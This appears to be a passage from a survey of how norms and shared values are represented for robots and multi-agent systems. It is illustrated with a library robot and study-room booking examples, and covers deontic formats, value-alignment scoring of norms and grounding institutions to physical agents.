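Their test of a good law balances these effects. The designer picks a set of focal states, which are situations that agents may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other agents legally do. For the shelving robot, the focal states might be standing at the returns trolley and standing at each of the shelves. A law against moving while readers are present would prevent every collision but fail the test, because the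 robot could not reach a shelf all day.

Shoham and Tennenholtz considered robots moving on a square grid of points, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. Their simplest law makes every robot follow one snaking route through all the points. The robots can't collide, even if none of them has sensors, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a point next to it, which takes up to about 10,000 steps on a 100 by 100 grid.

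A better law assumes that robots can detect others one step away and that there are only about √n of them. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original. Robots move right along odd rows and left along even ones, down odd columns and up even ones, and the first to reach a junction goes first. Within each block, robots enter, wait and leave by a fixed procedure. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that there are no collisions and that a trip of t steps takes at most t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible as the grid grows. Ignoring that term, a trip of 100 steps on the 100 by 100 grid would take about 300. Robots can switch off their engines during a compulsory wait that makes up much of the delay, so they use little extra energy on long trips.

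They designed these laws by hand. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, meaning a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because bans interact. In the proof, each step of a journey works only if the law bans some other action, which the agent may need for a later step. Choosing the bans is equivalent to 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which one sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds.

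This hardness result is less of an obstacle because a designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start work. The problem becomes tractable if a robot's state divides into a few separate parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

The greater weakness is that the model cannot represent a breach. A planner that discards every forbidden action cannot describe a reader who is talking or work out what that reader should do next. Tennenholtz adds that obeying the law may be irrational for some agents when different designers build them. Social laws therefore suit regimentation among robots whose programmers cooperate. A related method represents a norm as the set of trajectories that comply with it, so it can also express rules about the order of actions.

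### The institutional grammar

The notations so far are hard for a librarian to check. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) instead divides ordinary sentences into labelled fields, which give the scheme its name, ADICO. A later version, ABDICO, adds a field for the object, the person or thing that receives the action.

| Field | What it holds | The library norm |
|---|---|---|
| A: attributes | Whom the statement applies to | Everyone in the reading room |
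| B: object | Who or what receives the action | Other readers |
| D: deontic | Must, may or must not | Must not |
| I: aim | The action or outcome | Disturb with noise |
| C: conditions | When and where it applies | At all times except in an emergency |
| O: or else | The consequence of a breach | Or else staff will ask them to leave |

Crawford and Ostrom sort statements into rules, norms and shared strategies by which fields each contains. A rule has all five original fields. A norm lacks the "or else", and a shared strategy also lacks the deontic, as in "regulars work upstairs in exam week". Their "norm" is narrower than a norm in the general sense, which may or may not carry a fixed penalty. The "or else" field covers only consequences that the group has decided on in advance and given somebody the job of applying, so it excludes an angry look from someone at the next table.

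The object field in ABDICO lets a program list every norm that protects readers. A designer would want that list before using a robot around them. In ADICO, the words "other readers" would be somewhere inside the aim rather than in a field of their own. Later versions of the grammar also split the conditions into those that make a statement apply and those that limit how to carry out the action.

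The grammar began as a tool for analysing institutions rather than for programming agents. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to use it to code legislation, applying it to two pieces of US law. The grammar has no rules of inference, so a program cannot derive a new duty from two statements. Its deontic field does not record how strict a "must" is. The grammar can still record contrary-to-duty duties if the designer writes them as separate statements. For example, the reader's duty to apologise would have "after making noise" as its condition. Software can also run ABDICO statements directly if each field refers to something the software can observe.

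### Social metrics and what onlookers think

Being quiet is often a matter of degree, and it matters who hears the noise. Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a computational model of social norms*, represent norms by numbers that people try to keep high, which they call culture-sanctioned social metrics. Some are tangible, such as money and time, and others are not, such as dignity and politeness. Each metric has five parameters:

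CSSM(culture, metric, subject, perspective, estimator)

The estimator is the person making the estimate, and the perspective is the person whose opinion is being estimated. CSSM(Western, politeness, John, Mary, John) is John's estimate of how polite Mary thinks he is. Mary's real opinion is a separate number, and John's estimate of it may be wrong. The model treats beliefs about simple facts the same way, so it can represent what John thinks Mary believes.

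Bölöni and colleagues applied this to a trick they watched flower sellers play at the Spanish Steps in Rome in July 2012. In one case, a seller offered a couple a bouquet, which the man refused. The seller then gave the woman a single flower as if it were a present, moved away for 15 seconds, came back and asked the man for money. The man tried once, in a low voice, to return the flower, but the seller would not take it. The man paid, although he knew he was being cheated.

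The model explains this by what the man thinks the crowd believes. He and the seller both know that they never agreed on a sale. His estimate of the crowd's belief that they did, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises to about 0.25 when the woman takes the flower and to about 0.68 by the time the seller asks for money. The model turns such beliefs into social costs with an S-shaped curve:

L(x, K, M, B) = K / (1 + e^(−B(x−M)))

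K is the highest value the curve reaches, M is its midpoint and B is its steepness. The penalty for extreme rudeness contains the factor L(b, 1, 0.65, 8), where b is the crowd's supposed belief in a sale. This factor rises from about 0.04 just after the woman took the flower, when b is 0.25, to about 0.56 when b is 0.68. An outburst at the later point would therefore lower the man's politeness in the crowd's eyes by about fourteen times as much. When Bölöni and colleagues simulated an escalating argument, the man's dignity and politeness collapsed while the seller's hardly changed. By comparison, the model sets the price of the flower at 5 euros.

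In another case, the seller asked for money after only one second. The woman he had picked firmly ordered him to take the flower back, and he did. In the model, the crowd would not yet have believed there was a sale, so the seller would have lost more dignity than she would in a longer argument.

This is weak evidence that the model is correct. Bölöni and colleagues first described each effect in words, then fitted the curves to those descriptions using a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings. They tested the result on two attempted sales that they had already seen. They also saw customers throw the flower on the ground and walk away. The model's strength is that it represents other people's opinions precisely, which neither deontic logic nor social laws do.

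The library norm could become part of a metric such as CSSM(library regulars, consideration, robot, readers, robot), the robot's estimate of how considerate the readers think it is. Noise would lower this estimate, but by less if the readers believed there was an emergency. This version has a weakness: if the robot detected a fire before the readers knew about it, a robot scored only on their opinion would lose points for sounding the alarm.

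### When a norm conflicts with a goal

A robot that has books to shelve and a squeaking trolley must weigh its task against the norm. The BOID architecture, a 2001 agent design, handles such conflicts by ranking rules. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each component holds a set of if-then rules. The program starts from its observations. It then repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition is true and whose conclusion does not contradict anything it has already accepted, until no rule is left to apply.

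Suppose the robot's obligations include "if there is no emergency, leave the trolley where it is", and its desires include "if books are waiting, move the trolley". Books are waiting, and there is no emergency. The program applies whichever rule ranks higher, and this blocks the other. An agent that ranks obligations above desires leaves the trolley and is called social, while one that ranks desires higher moves it and is called selfish. Beliefs normally rank above everything else, so the agent does not mistake what it wants for what is true.

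Ranking whole components is crude, because a social agent will give up an important task to follow a trivial norm. Designers can rank individual rules instead, but then they have to decide where each rule goes in the ranking.

### When two norms conflict

The words "unless there is an emergency" settle one conflict in advance, but nobody can list every exception. If a reader is about to trip over the trolley, the robot ought to call out a warning, but it also ought to be quiet. Andrighetto and colleagues describe ranking the norms as an intuitively appealing way to model how such conflicts are resolved.

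An exception cancels a duty, whereas a higher-ranked norm only outweighs it. If a robot's norm of silence has an exception for fires, the robot can shout "fire" without owing anyone an apology. But if it startles forty readers to save one from a bruise because preventing injury ranks above silence, it has still broken the norm of silence and could reasonably apologise. If the designer writes every outweighed duty as an exception, the robot will have no grounds to apologise in the second case either.

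Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, derive the ranking from how strongly the community demands each norm. They point to an algorithm that works in a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent. It represents norms in temporal logic, a logic with terms such as "always" and "until", and searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty for violations. The penalty is larger for stronger norms and for longer violations.

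Adding up penalties can give strange results. Suppose that noise carries a penalty of 2 points a second and that letting a reader get hurt carries a penalty of 50. A two-second warning adds only 4 points, so the robot rightly calls out. But if a glass has broken in the aisle and vacuuming it up takes 30 seconds, the noise adds 60 points, and the robot leaves the glass where somebody could step on it. A strict ranking would avoid this mistake, but it would let even a tiny risk of injury justify any amount of noise. A designer could combine the two methods by ranking safety strictly above everything else and adding up penalties among the lesser norms.

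Malle and colleagues point out that checking every possible plan against every norm would also take too long. They suggest planning mainly with the prescriptions for the current context, because these are few and safe to pursue if the agent has recognised the context correctly.

### Norms as costs in a reward function

Agents that learn or plan in a Markov game already maximise a reward, so the simplest way to add norms is to subtract a penalty for each violation:

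total reward = task reward − (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

Each v is 1 when the agent is breaking that norm and 0 otherwise, and each w is the size of the penalty. The logician Alan Ross Anderson had proposed something similar for deontic logic, defining an obligatory act as one whose omission necessarily makes the agent liable to a sanction. The numerical version gives the sanction a size, so the agent can weigh it against what it gains by breaking the norm. A robot that earns 1 point for each book it shelves and loses 3 for making noise will take a noisy short cut whenever that lets it shelve more than three extra books.

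A common objection is that a plain reward cannot distinguish a community's norm from one person's preference. Suppose the robot loses 3 points for making noise, because readers demand silence, and 3 points for blocking the desk by the window, because one student likes to sit there. The desk penalty should be removed when the student graduates, and a second robot should learn only the noise penalty. The reward function does not record this difference, because it contains only the same number for both.

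This arguably makes no difference to how a single robot behaves if an attentive designer keeps the numbers up to date, but it matters once the robot has to explain itself to a reader or notice by itself that a norm has changed.

Another reply is to put people's reactions into the reward, so that the robot loses points whenever somebody objects. It would then lose more points for noise than for blocking the desk, because many readers would complain about noise and only one about the desk. But this rewards the robot for avoiding complaints rather than for being quiet, so the robot would have no reason to follow a norm when nobody was there to object.

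The strongest reply is to store each norm as a separate record, with its community and deontic force, and calculate the penalty from that record. The planner still receives a single number for each plan, and the program can look up which community a norm belongs to and how strict it is. The objection then applies only to designs that discard the record after calculating the number.

A designer could also combine the notations by collecting the library's norms in ABDICO, translating the ones that lead to further duties into deontic logic, and expressing the robot's safety limits as a social law.

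| Notation | The library norm | Job it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-place deontic logic | O(quiet/no emergency) | Working out who has broken a duty and what they should do next | Does not record how strict a duty is |
| Social law | ⟨make noise, no emergency⟩ | Coordinating robots whose programmers cooperate | Cannot describe a breach |
| ADICO and ABDICO | Everyone must not disturb other readers with noise, except in an emergency, or else staff will ask them to leave | Collecting rules from documents and checking them with staff | Has no rules of inference |
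| Social metrics | CSSM(regulars, consideration, robot, readers, robot) | Estimating how an action looks to onlookers | Needs numbers fitted to the designer's own descriptions and turns bans into trade-offs |
| BOID | Obligation: if no emergency, be quiet | Ranking duties against an agent's own goals | Gives crude results when it ranks whole components |
| Cost in a reward function | −w while making noise with no emergency | Planning and learning in a Markov game | Does not record whose norm it is |

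## Representing shared values and choosing norms that serve them

The library's norms are now in a form a program can use, but nobody has checked whether they are good. The committee wants fair access to study rooms, yet the written rules let one student hold the same room for six days in a row. To compare possible new rules, the designer has to define "fair access" as something a program can calculate, then predict how each rule would affect it.

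### From an ideal to a measurable goal

Nieves Montes, Nardine Osman, Carles Sierra and colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona have developed a method for representing shared values and choosing norms that serve them. The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* sets out the philosophy behind it, starting from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. In this theory, a value becomes a different goal in each situation. Equality might mean redistributing wealth in a tax system and splitting the chores evenly at home. A program cannot work with the abstract ideal, so the designer gives it the specific goal. Researchers call this grounding the value's meaning.

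Most planning programs treat a goal as either met or not met, and drop it once they meet it. A goal that represents a value has to stay active, and the program should score how fully the current state satisfies it.

Norms are the means of steering a society towards such goals. The group uses "norm" to mean a rule laid down by an authority or by the agents themselves, so a tax rate is a norm even if people don't demand it of each other. The paper holds that no norm is moral in itself, and that a norm serves a value only through its effects. Software agents may propose and negotiate norms, but people decide which values count and what those values mean.

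The paper rejects the alternative of training agents on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, because the goal behind the examples would remain hidden, possibly even from the designer. An action is also hard to label if it serves one value but harms another.

Other researchers state directly how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* calls such a statement a norm promotion function. A librarian could say, without running a simulation, that a limit on bookings promotes fairness by 0.7, but this number is only as accurate as the librarian's guess about what the limit will do.

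### Scoring a norm by its effects

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, define a value through preferences between states of the world. For each member and each value, a function Prf(s, s′) gives a number from −1 to 1 for how much that member prefers state s′ to state s. A norm changes what an action leads to. Under a 20 per cent income tax, for example, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the earner has less money than before the tax existed. The alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average preference over every step of every trajectory that is possible under the norm:

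Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf_v(s, s′) over all steps of all trajectories) / (total number of steps)

A positive result means that the average step is an improvement according to that value. There are usually too many trajectories to check them all, so a program samples some at random.

Sierra and colleagues tried this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 points if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player nothing. They compared a world without taxes, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from gains of 0 or 3, 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. One of their four preference functions for equality was the fall in the relative gap between the players' accumulated points x and y:

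Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the incremental tax was best on this definition. For a player who cared only about personal gain, having no tax was always best or tied for best. When both players chose at random, the three norms tied on every definition.

The incremental tax leaves each player with 3 points after mutual cooperation, the same as after mutual defection, so players who can think ahead would gain nothing by cooperating. This simulation could not detect that effect because its players chose their actions at random, regardless of the tax.

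This preference function also hides what happens along the way. Each step adds the gap before it and subtracts the gap after it, so everything cancels except the first and last states. A game in which one player was far ahead until the final round gets the same score as one that stayed level throughout, provided both end level. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, adopt a simpler definition that looks only at the end. A function f_v scores any state from −1 to 1, and the alignment of a set of norms N is the expected score of the final state:

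Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)]

A designer could instead average the score over all the states visited, or take the lowest. Either would be wiser for study rooms, because a rule could shut half the people out in exam week and still leave everyone with equal hours by the end of term.

### Two ways to share a study room

Suppose four students divide 12 hours a week in the last free study room. Ana writes 4 pages an hour there, Ben writes 2, and Cleo and Dan write 1 each. Norm A gives each student 3 hours. Norm B gives 6 hours each to the two fastest writers and none to the others.

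Montes and Sierra score equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For n people, G is the sum of the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of people, divided by 2n² times the average amount. Under norm B the differences in hours add up to 48, so G = 48 / (2 × 16 × 3) = 0.5. For output, we can use a score that runs from −1 for no pages to 1 for the 48 pages Ana could write if she had the room to herself.

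| | Hours | Equality score | Pages | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Norm B | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 0 | 36 | 0.5 |

If equality has weight w and output has weight 1 − w, norm A's total score is w and norm B's is 0.5 × (1 − w). The scores are equal at w = 1/3. Norm A scores higher when w is above 1/3 (0.5 to 0.25 at w = 0.5), and norm B scores higher when w is below it (0.4 to 0.2 at w = 0.2).

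The choice of how to measure equality matters as much as the weight, but a committee could overlook it. If equality concerns the pages people finish rather than the hours they get, norm A scores only 0.375 for equality, because Ana still writes four times as much as Dan, and norm B scores −0.17. The ranking now reverses at a weight of 0.48. A committee that had settled on a weight of 0.4 would therefore choose norm A if it measured hours and norm B if it measured pages.

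### Searching for the best norms

With two candidates a designer can do the arithmetic by hand. Montes and Sierra let a program search through a whole family of norms in a simulated society of 200 agents. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100, and at every step the program sorts them into five equal groups from poorest to richest. Ten agents always try to evade tax. There are four norms, with 12 adjustable numbers between them:

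- the tax rate for each wealth group
- the share of the common fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5 per cent
- the chance of catching an evader, which cannot exceed one half
- the fine for those who are caught

Equality is again 1 − 2G, now applied to wealth. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and its score rises from −1 if no evaders are in the poorest fifth to 1 if all of them are.

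The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random sets of norms, scores each one by simulating 500 trajectories of ten steps, combines the better sets into new ones and repeats. Montes and Sierra ran it for each of the two values, for the product of the two scores, and for the best compromise, meaning the norms whose lower score is as high as possible.

| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness |
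|---|---|---|
| No change from the start | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Best compromise | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms chosen for equality almost eliminate differences in wealth, lowering the Gini index from about 0.33 to 0.025. But they leave only about 36 per cent of the evaders in the poorest fifth, and in the sample run that Montes and Sierra plotted, most evaders became the richest people. The combined score for the product was 0.66, lower than either value reached alone.

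Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each norm contributes to alignment. They add the four norms one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in alignment when each one is added. The four averages add up to the total gain over the starting state. Tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 gained in equality. For fairness, redistribution contributes 0.45, about as much as detection (0.46) or fines (0.42).

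To punish evaders, the program taxes the two richest groups at 72 and 66 per cent, because undetected evaders rise into them, and gives 42 per cent of the fund to the middle group, where there are few evaders. It also keeps money from flowing into the poorest group, so evaders who land there stay there. As a result, many law-abiding agents end up in the lower half of the wealth range, which the goal allowed because it specified only where evaders should finish.

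*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) adapts the method to search for norms that serve several values at once, including the values of groups that want different things. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) extends the alignment formula to Markov decision processes.

### One value with several meanings

A single formula for fairness will not suit every community. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) gives the example of uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. Single mothers who used it understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who asked for help but never offered it. Volunteers supporting older people rejected this definition, since the older people mostly asked for help and nobody minded. The volunteers understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among themselves.

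Osman and d'Inverno store such meanings in a taxonomy, with the general value at the top and narrower versions below it. The lowest items are properties that a program can check, such as the ratio of a member's requests to offers. Each item has an importance from −1 to 1, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's. The structure stays the same in a new context, but the importances change, so a community can exclude a meaning it rejects by setting its importance to zero. The library could store both "equal hours" and "priority for those with deadlines" under fair access, and give the second more importance in exam week.

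The alignment of a community's behaviour is then a weighted average over the properties:

alignment = (I₁s₁ + I₂s₂ + …) / number of properties

The formula averages I × s across the properties, where I is a property's importance and s is how far the behaviour satisfies it. In the paper's example, give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and the division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, so the score is 0.475. Even perfect behaviour would score only 0.75 here, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance. Scores are therefore comparable within one community but not between communities that assign importance differently.

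LLM agents bring values of their own. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 values that the language model Claude expressed in real conversations, and arranged them in four levels under five broad headings. Some, such as logical coherence, are missing from most frameworks psychologists use for human values. *Application-Driven Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems built from LLM agents, proposes layers in which universal values constrain those of nations and industries, which in turn constrain those of an organisation. The layers leave out the values of individuals, where many of the library's disputes would begin.

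### Combining several people's values

The committee needs one booking rule, but its members weigh fairness and quiet differently. Sierra and colleagues describe two ways to derive a group's preference from those of its members. One can combine each person's values into a single preference and then combine these across people, or combine people's preferences on each value first and then combine the values. Both methods give the same result with plain averages, but not in general.

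For example, suppose Ana scores a new rule 0.8 for fairness and −0.4 for quiet, and Ben does the reverse. A cautious committee combines their scores by taking the lowest across values and the average across people. If it first takes each person's lowest score, it gets −0.4 for both Ana and Ben, so the average is −0.4 and it rejects the rule. If it first averages across people for each value, the same scores give 0.2 for both fairness and quiet, so the lowest is 0.2 and it accepts the rule.

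Even with one number per person, there are several defensible ways to combine them. One family of methods picks the group value closest to everyone's, but the methods differ in how they combine the individual distances. Suppose five readers give quiet a weight of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The utilitarian choice minimises the total distance, which gives the median, 0.2. The egalitarian choice minimises the largest distance, which gives the midpoint between the extremes, 0.5, a weight none of the readers holds. The midpoint also gives people a reason to exaggerate, since the fifth reader could move it to 0.55 by claiming a weight of 1.

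*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* suggests letting agents negotiate over norms and then inferring the community's social values from the norms they agree on. These values would be those of a hypothetical "socially equivalent agent" for whom the agreed norms are the best possible. The paper leaves open whether such an agent always exists and whether there could be more than one. The inferred values would also reflect bargaining power, so if one group dominated the negotiation, its preferences would be presented as those of the whole community.

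Data on real people show what a single set of values leaves out. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. They assumed three values, namely saving time, saving money and comfort. Each route e has a score A for each value, and a traveller's overall score for the route is a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1:

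A(e) = w_time A_time(e) + w_cost A_cost(e) + w_comfort A_comfort(e)

The model then predicts the probability that a traveller prefers route e to route e′:

p = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′))

A single set of weights for all travellers matched 80.7 per cent of their choices and put practically all the weight on comfort. Using three groups, each with its own weights, raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers were in a group that cared about comfort, 88 in one that cared mostly about time, and 38 in one that cared about cost. A railway that relied on the single set would give almost no weight to time or cost, although about a third of its passengers belong to groups that put one of these first.

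A gain of under four points is small, and allowing more groups generally improves fit. Stronger evidence that the groups are real comes from trip purpose, which was not used in training. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that cared about time but only 9 per cent of all travellers, and people on shopping trips were about twice as common in the cost group as overall.

The evidence for the three values is weaker than the evidence for the groups. The program reproduced the values' meanings perfectly, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had written those meanings themselves. No traveller had said what comfort meant; the researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where one was better and the other worse, any comfort score was allowed, and they suggest that this may be why comfort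 dominated the single set of weights.

Two papers extend value learning from single choices to sequences of actions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn both what the values mean and how an agent weighs them, and test this on simulated firefighters and drivers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a society as several groups that share one meaning for each value but weigh the values differently. A known limit of learning from behaviour is that many different rewards can explain the same actions. For example, a student who always books the ground-floor room may care about wheelchair access or about being near the coffee machine.

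### Objections and replies

Any measurable goal is a stand-in for the value, and a program that searches hard enough will exploit the difference between them. The tax simulation did this when it impoverished honest agents to punish ten evaders. Mistakes in the stand-in can also go unnoticed. Osman and d'Inverno wanted to discourage members from asking for more help than they offer, but their printed formula counts the value "give and take" as satisfied when requests divided by offers is greater than 1, and the score rises with the ratio. A member with ten requests and one offer would therefore score higher than a member with one request and ten offers. The fraction is presumably upside down, but nothing in the later calculations would reveal the error.

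Defenders reply that a machine needs some measurable target, and that people can inspect and correct a written one. The error in the formula supports their argument, since a reader can find it in a minute, whereas the same error in a neural network could stay hidden for years. Montes and Sierra also offer their Shapley values so that designers can examine the results before adopting them. A designer should be suspicious that redistribution contributes so much to "fairness", but the program calculates that contribution from the same stand-in for fairness, so the result can't show that the stand-in is wrong. Someone still has to show the simulated outcomes to the people who hold the value and ask whether this is what they meant.

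Some people object to judging norms by outcomes because they think some actions, such as lying, are wrong whatever the result. Osman and d'Inverno answer that a property can refer to an action as well as to its results, so "no member lied" can be part of a value's definition. This works, but the designer then has to decide how much lying a good outcome can outweigh. The objectors refuse to make that trade, so a fixed prohibition outside the score would suit them better.

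The objection that the results depend on the simulated agents is harder to answer. In the tax example, evaders never reform, honest agents never start to cheat, and nobody works less or moves away, even though the norms that maximise the product tax one group at 79 per cent. Montes and Sierra say that they left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on who makes up the society. In the study room, a change in the agents' behaviour alone can greatly change the results of a norm. If Cleo and Dan hand their hours to Ana, norm A produces 42 pages instead of 24, and its equality score falls from 1 to −0.25.

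A designer can run the search with several different populations and prefer norms that do tolerably well in all of them. LLM agents could simulate the library's members, since they can at least react to a rule. But language models underestimate how much norms differ between societies, so the simulated members might be more alike than the real ones. The library would probably learn more from trying a rule in one room for two weeks.

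Technical methods cannot resolve disagreement among members. Recording each group's values separately avoids pretending that everyone agrees, and sometimes the library can satisfy each group by having a silent floor and a talking floor. When only one room is left, the committee still has to choose, and it can use the model only to see which groups would lose out under each choice.

### Disputed concepts

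Researchers have not agreed on what these models represent. In 2025, De Vos and colleagues organised a seminar for 36 people from computing, law, philosophy and related fields, where one of four working groups examined whether the field's basic concepts can be defined consistently. Unlike the Barcelona group, the organisers place a policy, an explicit representation that guides an autonomous party's decisions, between norms and the mechanisms that carry them out. They also distinguish whether a policy represents what people need from whether a design respects the policy and whether actual behaviour follows it. An alignment score depends on the designer's definition of the value, so it cannot establish whether the policy represents what people need.

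Researchers also disagree about who can hold values. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* argues that only people can connect an abstract value with a concrete goal, so agents that choose their own norms are still serving human values. Zeng and colleagues write that agents can hold values too, and can acquire them through their design and their interactions with one another. If the library's booking agent began to favour students who write politely, this would be a fault in the goal somebody gave it, according to the first view. Zeng and colleagues' view implies that the agent could have acquired a value while operating, so the designer would have to look for the source in its interactions as well as its instructions.

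## Defining an institution and connecting it to people, robots and objects

Suppose the committee has settled on its norms for loans and study rooms. The norms refer to borrowers, desks and loans, but the shelving robot's sensors can only detect people, a counter by the door and a book passing between people. The designer therefore needs a record of which person is the borrower, which counter is the desk and which movement counts as a loan, and must be able to update it when a new student or a second robot arrives.

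*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) presents a formal framework that separates an institution's roles from the humans and robots that fill them, and connects those roles to physical actions. Earlier tools such as ISLANDER and MOISE also separate roles from agents, but they lack the connection to physical actions.

### Institution, domain and grounding

An institution in this framework has four parts:

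I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

Arts (short for "artifacts") are the objects that the norms mention. For a library loan, the arts might be Book and Desk, the roles Borrower and Librarian, and the actions Lend and Return. A norm applies a qualifier, such as "must" or "before", to one or more triples of a role, an action and an object. For example, "A borrower must return the book" becomes must(Borrower, Return, Book). A second role can replace the object, as in a rule that the librarian must remind the borrower. Cardinality norms set how many agents may hold a role, such as one goalkeeper per team.

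The institution does not name any actual people or things. These belong to the domain:

D = ⟨A, O, B, F, R⟩

| Symbol | Contents | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agents | Ana, Ben, the shelving robot |
| O | Physical things | A copy of *Middlemarch*, the counter by the door |
| B | Behaviours | Hand over, take, scan |
| F | Affordances: which agent can perform which behaviour with which thing | The robot can scan *Middlemarch* |
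| R | State variables: properties that can change | Where the robot is, whether it is scanning |

A trajectory records the value of every state variable at each moment of a period.

Grounding connects the institution to the domain:

G = ⟨G_A, G_B, G_O⟩

G_A assigns roles to agents, G_B links the institution's actions to behaviours, and G_O links its objects to things. Grounding is in effect a list of counts-as rules, such as "scanning a book counts as lending it". One behaviour can count as several actions and one thing as several objects, but each agent can hold only one role.

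Children who decide to play football in a meadow do something similar when they agree that two trees are the goalposts and Tom is the goalkeeper. Robots at a football contest, or a mixed team of humans and robots, could play by the same institution with a different grounding. An agent joins or leaves when somebody changes G_A. If the library buys a second robot, the designer adds it to the domain and gives it a role without changing the norms.

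### What each qualifier requires

A program must still be told what to look for in a record of events. Tomic and colleagues define a norm's meaning in a domain as the set of all trajectories that comply with it. In the formulas below, A_role contains the agents who hold the role, B_act the behaviours that count as the action, and O_art the things that count as the object. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

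must(role, act, art): ∀a ∈ A_role ∃b ∈ B_act ∃t such that active(b, a) is true at t

Every agent in the role performs the action at least once. The object plays no part in this formula.

use(role, act, art): ∀a ∈ A_role ∀b ∈ B_act ∀t ∃o ∈ O_art such that, if active(b, a) is true at t, then usedObject(b, a) = o at t

Whenever an agent in the role performs the action, it does so with the right kind of thing.

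at(role, act, art): ∀a ∈ A_role ∀b ∈ B_act ∀t ∃o ∈ O_art such that, if active(b, a) is true at t, then position(b, a) = position(o) at t

Whenever an agent in the role performs the action, it does so in the same place as the object.

before((role₁, act₁, art₁), (role₂, act₂, art₂)): ∀a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, t₁, t₂, if active(b₁, a₁) is true at t₁ and active(b₂, a₂) is true at t₂, then t₁ < t₂

Every performance of the first action comes before every performance of the second.

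Designers can add other qualifiers if the domain has the state variables those qualifiers depend on. For example, a norm of silence could require the variable for a behaviour's volume to stay low.

Of these four qualifiers, only "must" requires anything to happen. The other three are conditional, so a trajectory in which nobody does anything complies with them. A customer who takes a battery and never pays has not broken "pay before taking the goods", because only a payment made after taking the goods would break it. The designer has to add "must pay" to make the theft a violation.

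The formula for "before" is also too strict for repeat customers. If someone pays for a battery, takes it and then pays for another, they break the norm because the second payment comes after they took the first battery. A designer could avoid this by treating each purchase as a separate trajectory.

### Admissibility and adherence

A grounding is admissible if the agents can do what their roles demand and each role has a permitted number of agents. For every "must" norm, the program checks this condition:

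∀a ∈ A_role ∃b ∈ B_act ∃o ∈ O_art such that (a, b, o) ∈ F

Each agent in the role must be capable of at least one behaviour that counts as the required action, with at least one thing that counts as the required object. For example, if lending is done by scanning, a robot without a scanner could not be the librarian.

Admissibility concerns each duty separately, so a grounding can be admissible even if the robot cannot follow the norms. For example, the robot might be able to scan books and carry them to the desk, but need ten minutes for a trip that the norms require it to make in five.

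A trajectory, which describes what happened, adheres to an institution if it belongs to the set of trajectories permitted by each of the institution's norms. If it breaches even one norm, the whole trajectory does not adhere.

Tomic and colleagues check whether a recorded trajectory adheres to the norms by solving a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values that meet a list of conditions together. Each unknown is the entire history of one state variable over the period, and each norm is a condition on those histories. Further conditions fix every history to what was recorded, so the problem has a solution exactly when the trajectory adheres.

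In this general form the problem is too large to be practical, because the value of an unknown could be any possible history. Tomic and colleagues therefore assume that state variables change in steps, and use one unknown for each stretch of time in which a variable keeps the same value. A record of who holds a study room from noon to six contains 21,600 values at one per second, but only four stretches if four students use the room one after another. The assumption suits bookings better than movement, because a moving robot's position changes continuously and the designer would first have to divide the floor into regions.

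Checking a finished record needs no search, since the record fixes every value and the program only has to test each condition. The formulation is more useful for planning, where future values are not yet fixed and a planner can search for ones that satisfy the same conditions.

### A robot buys a battery

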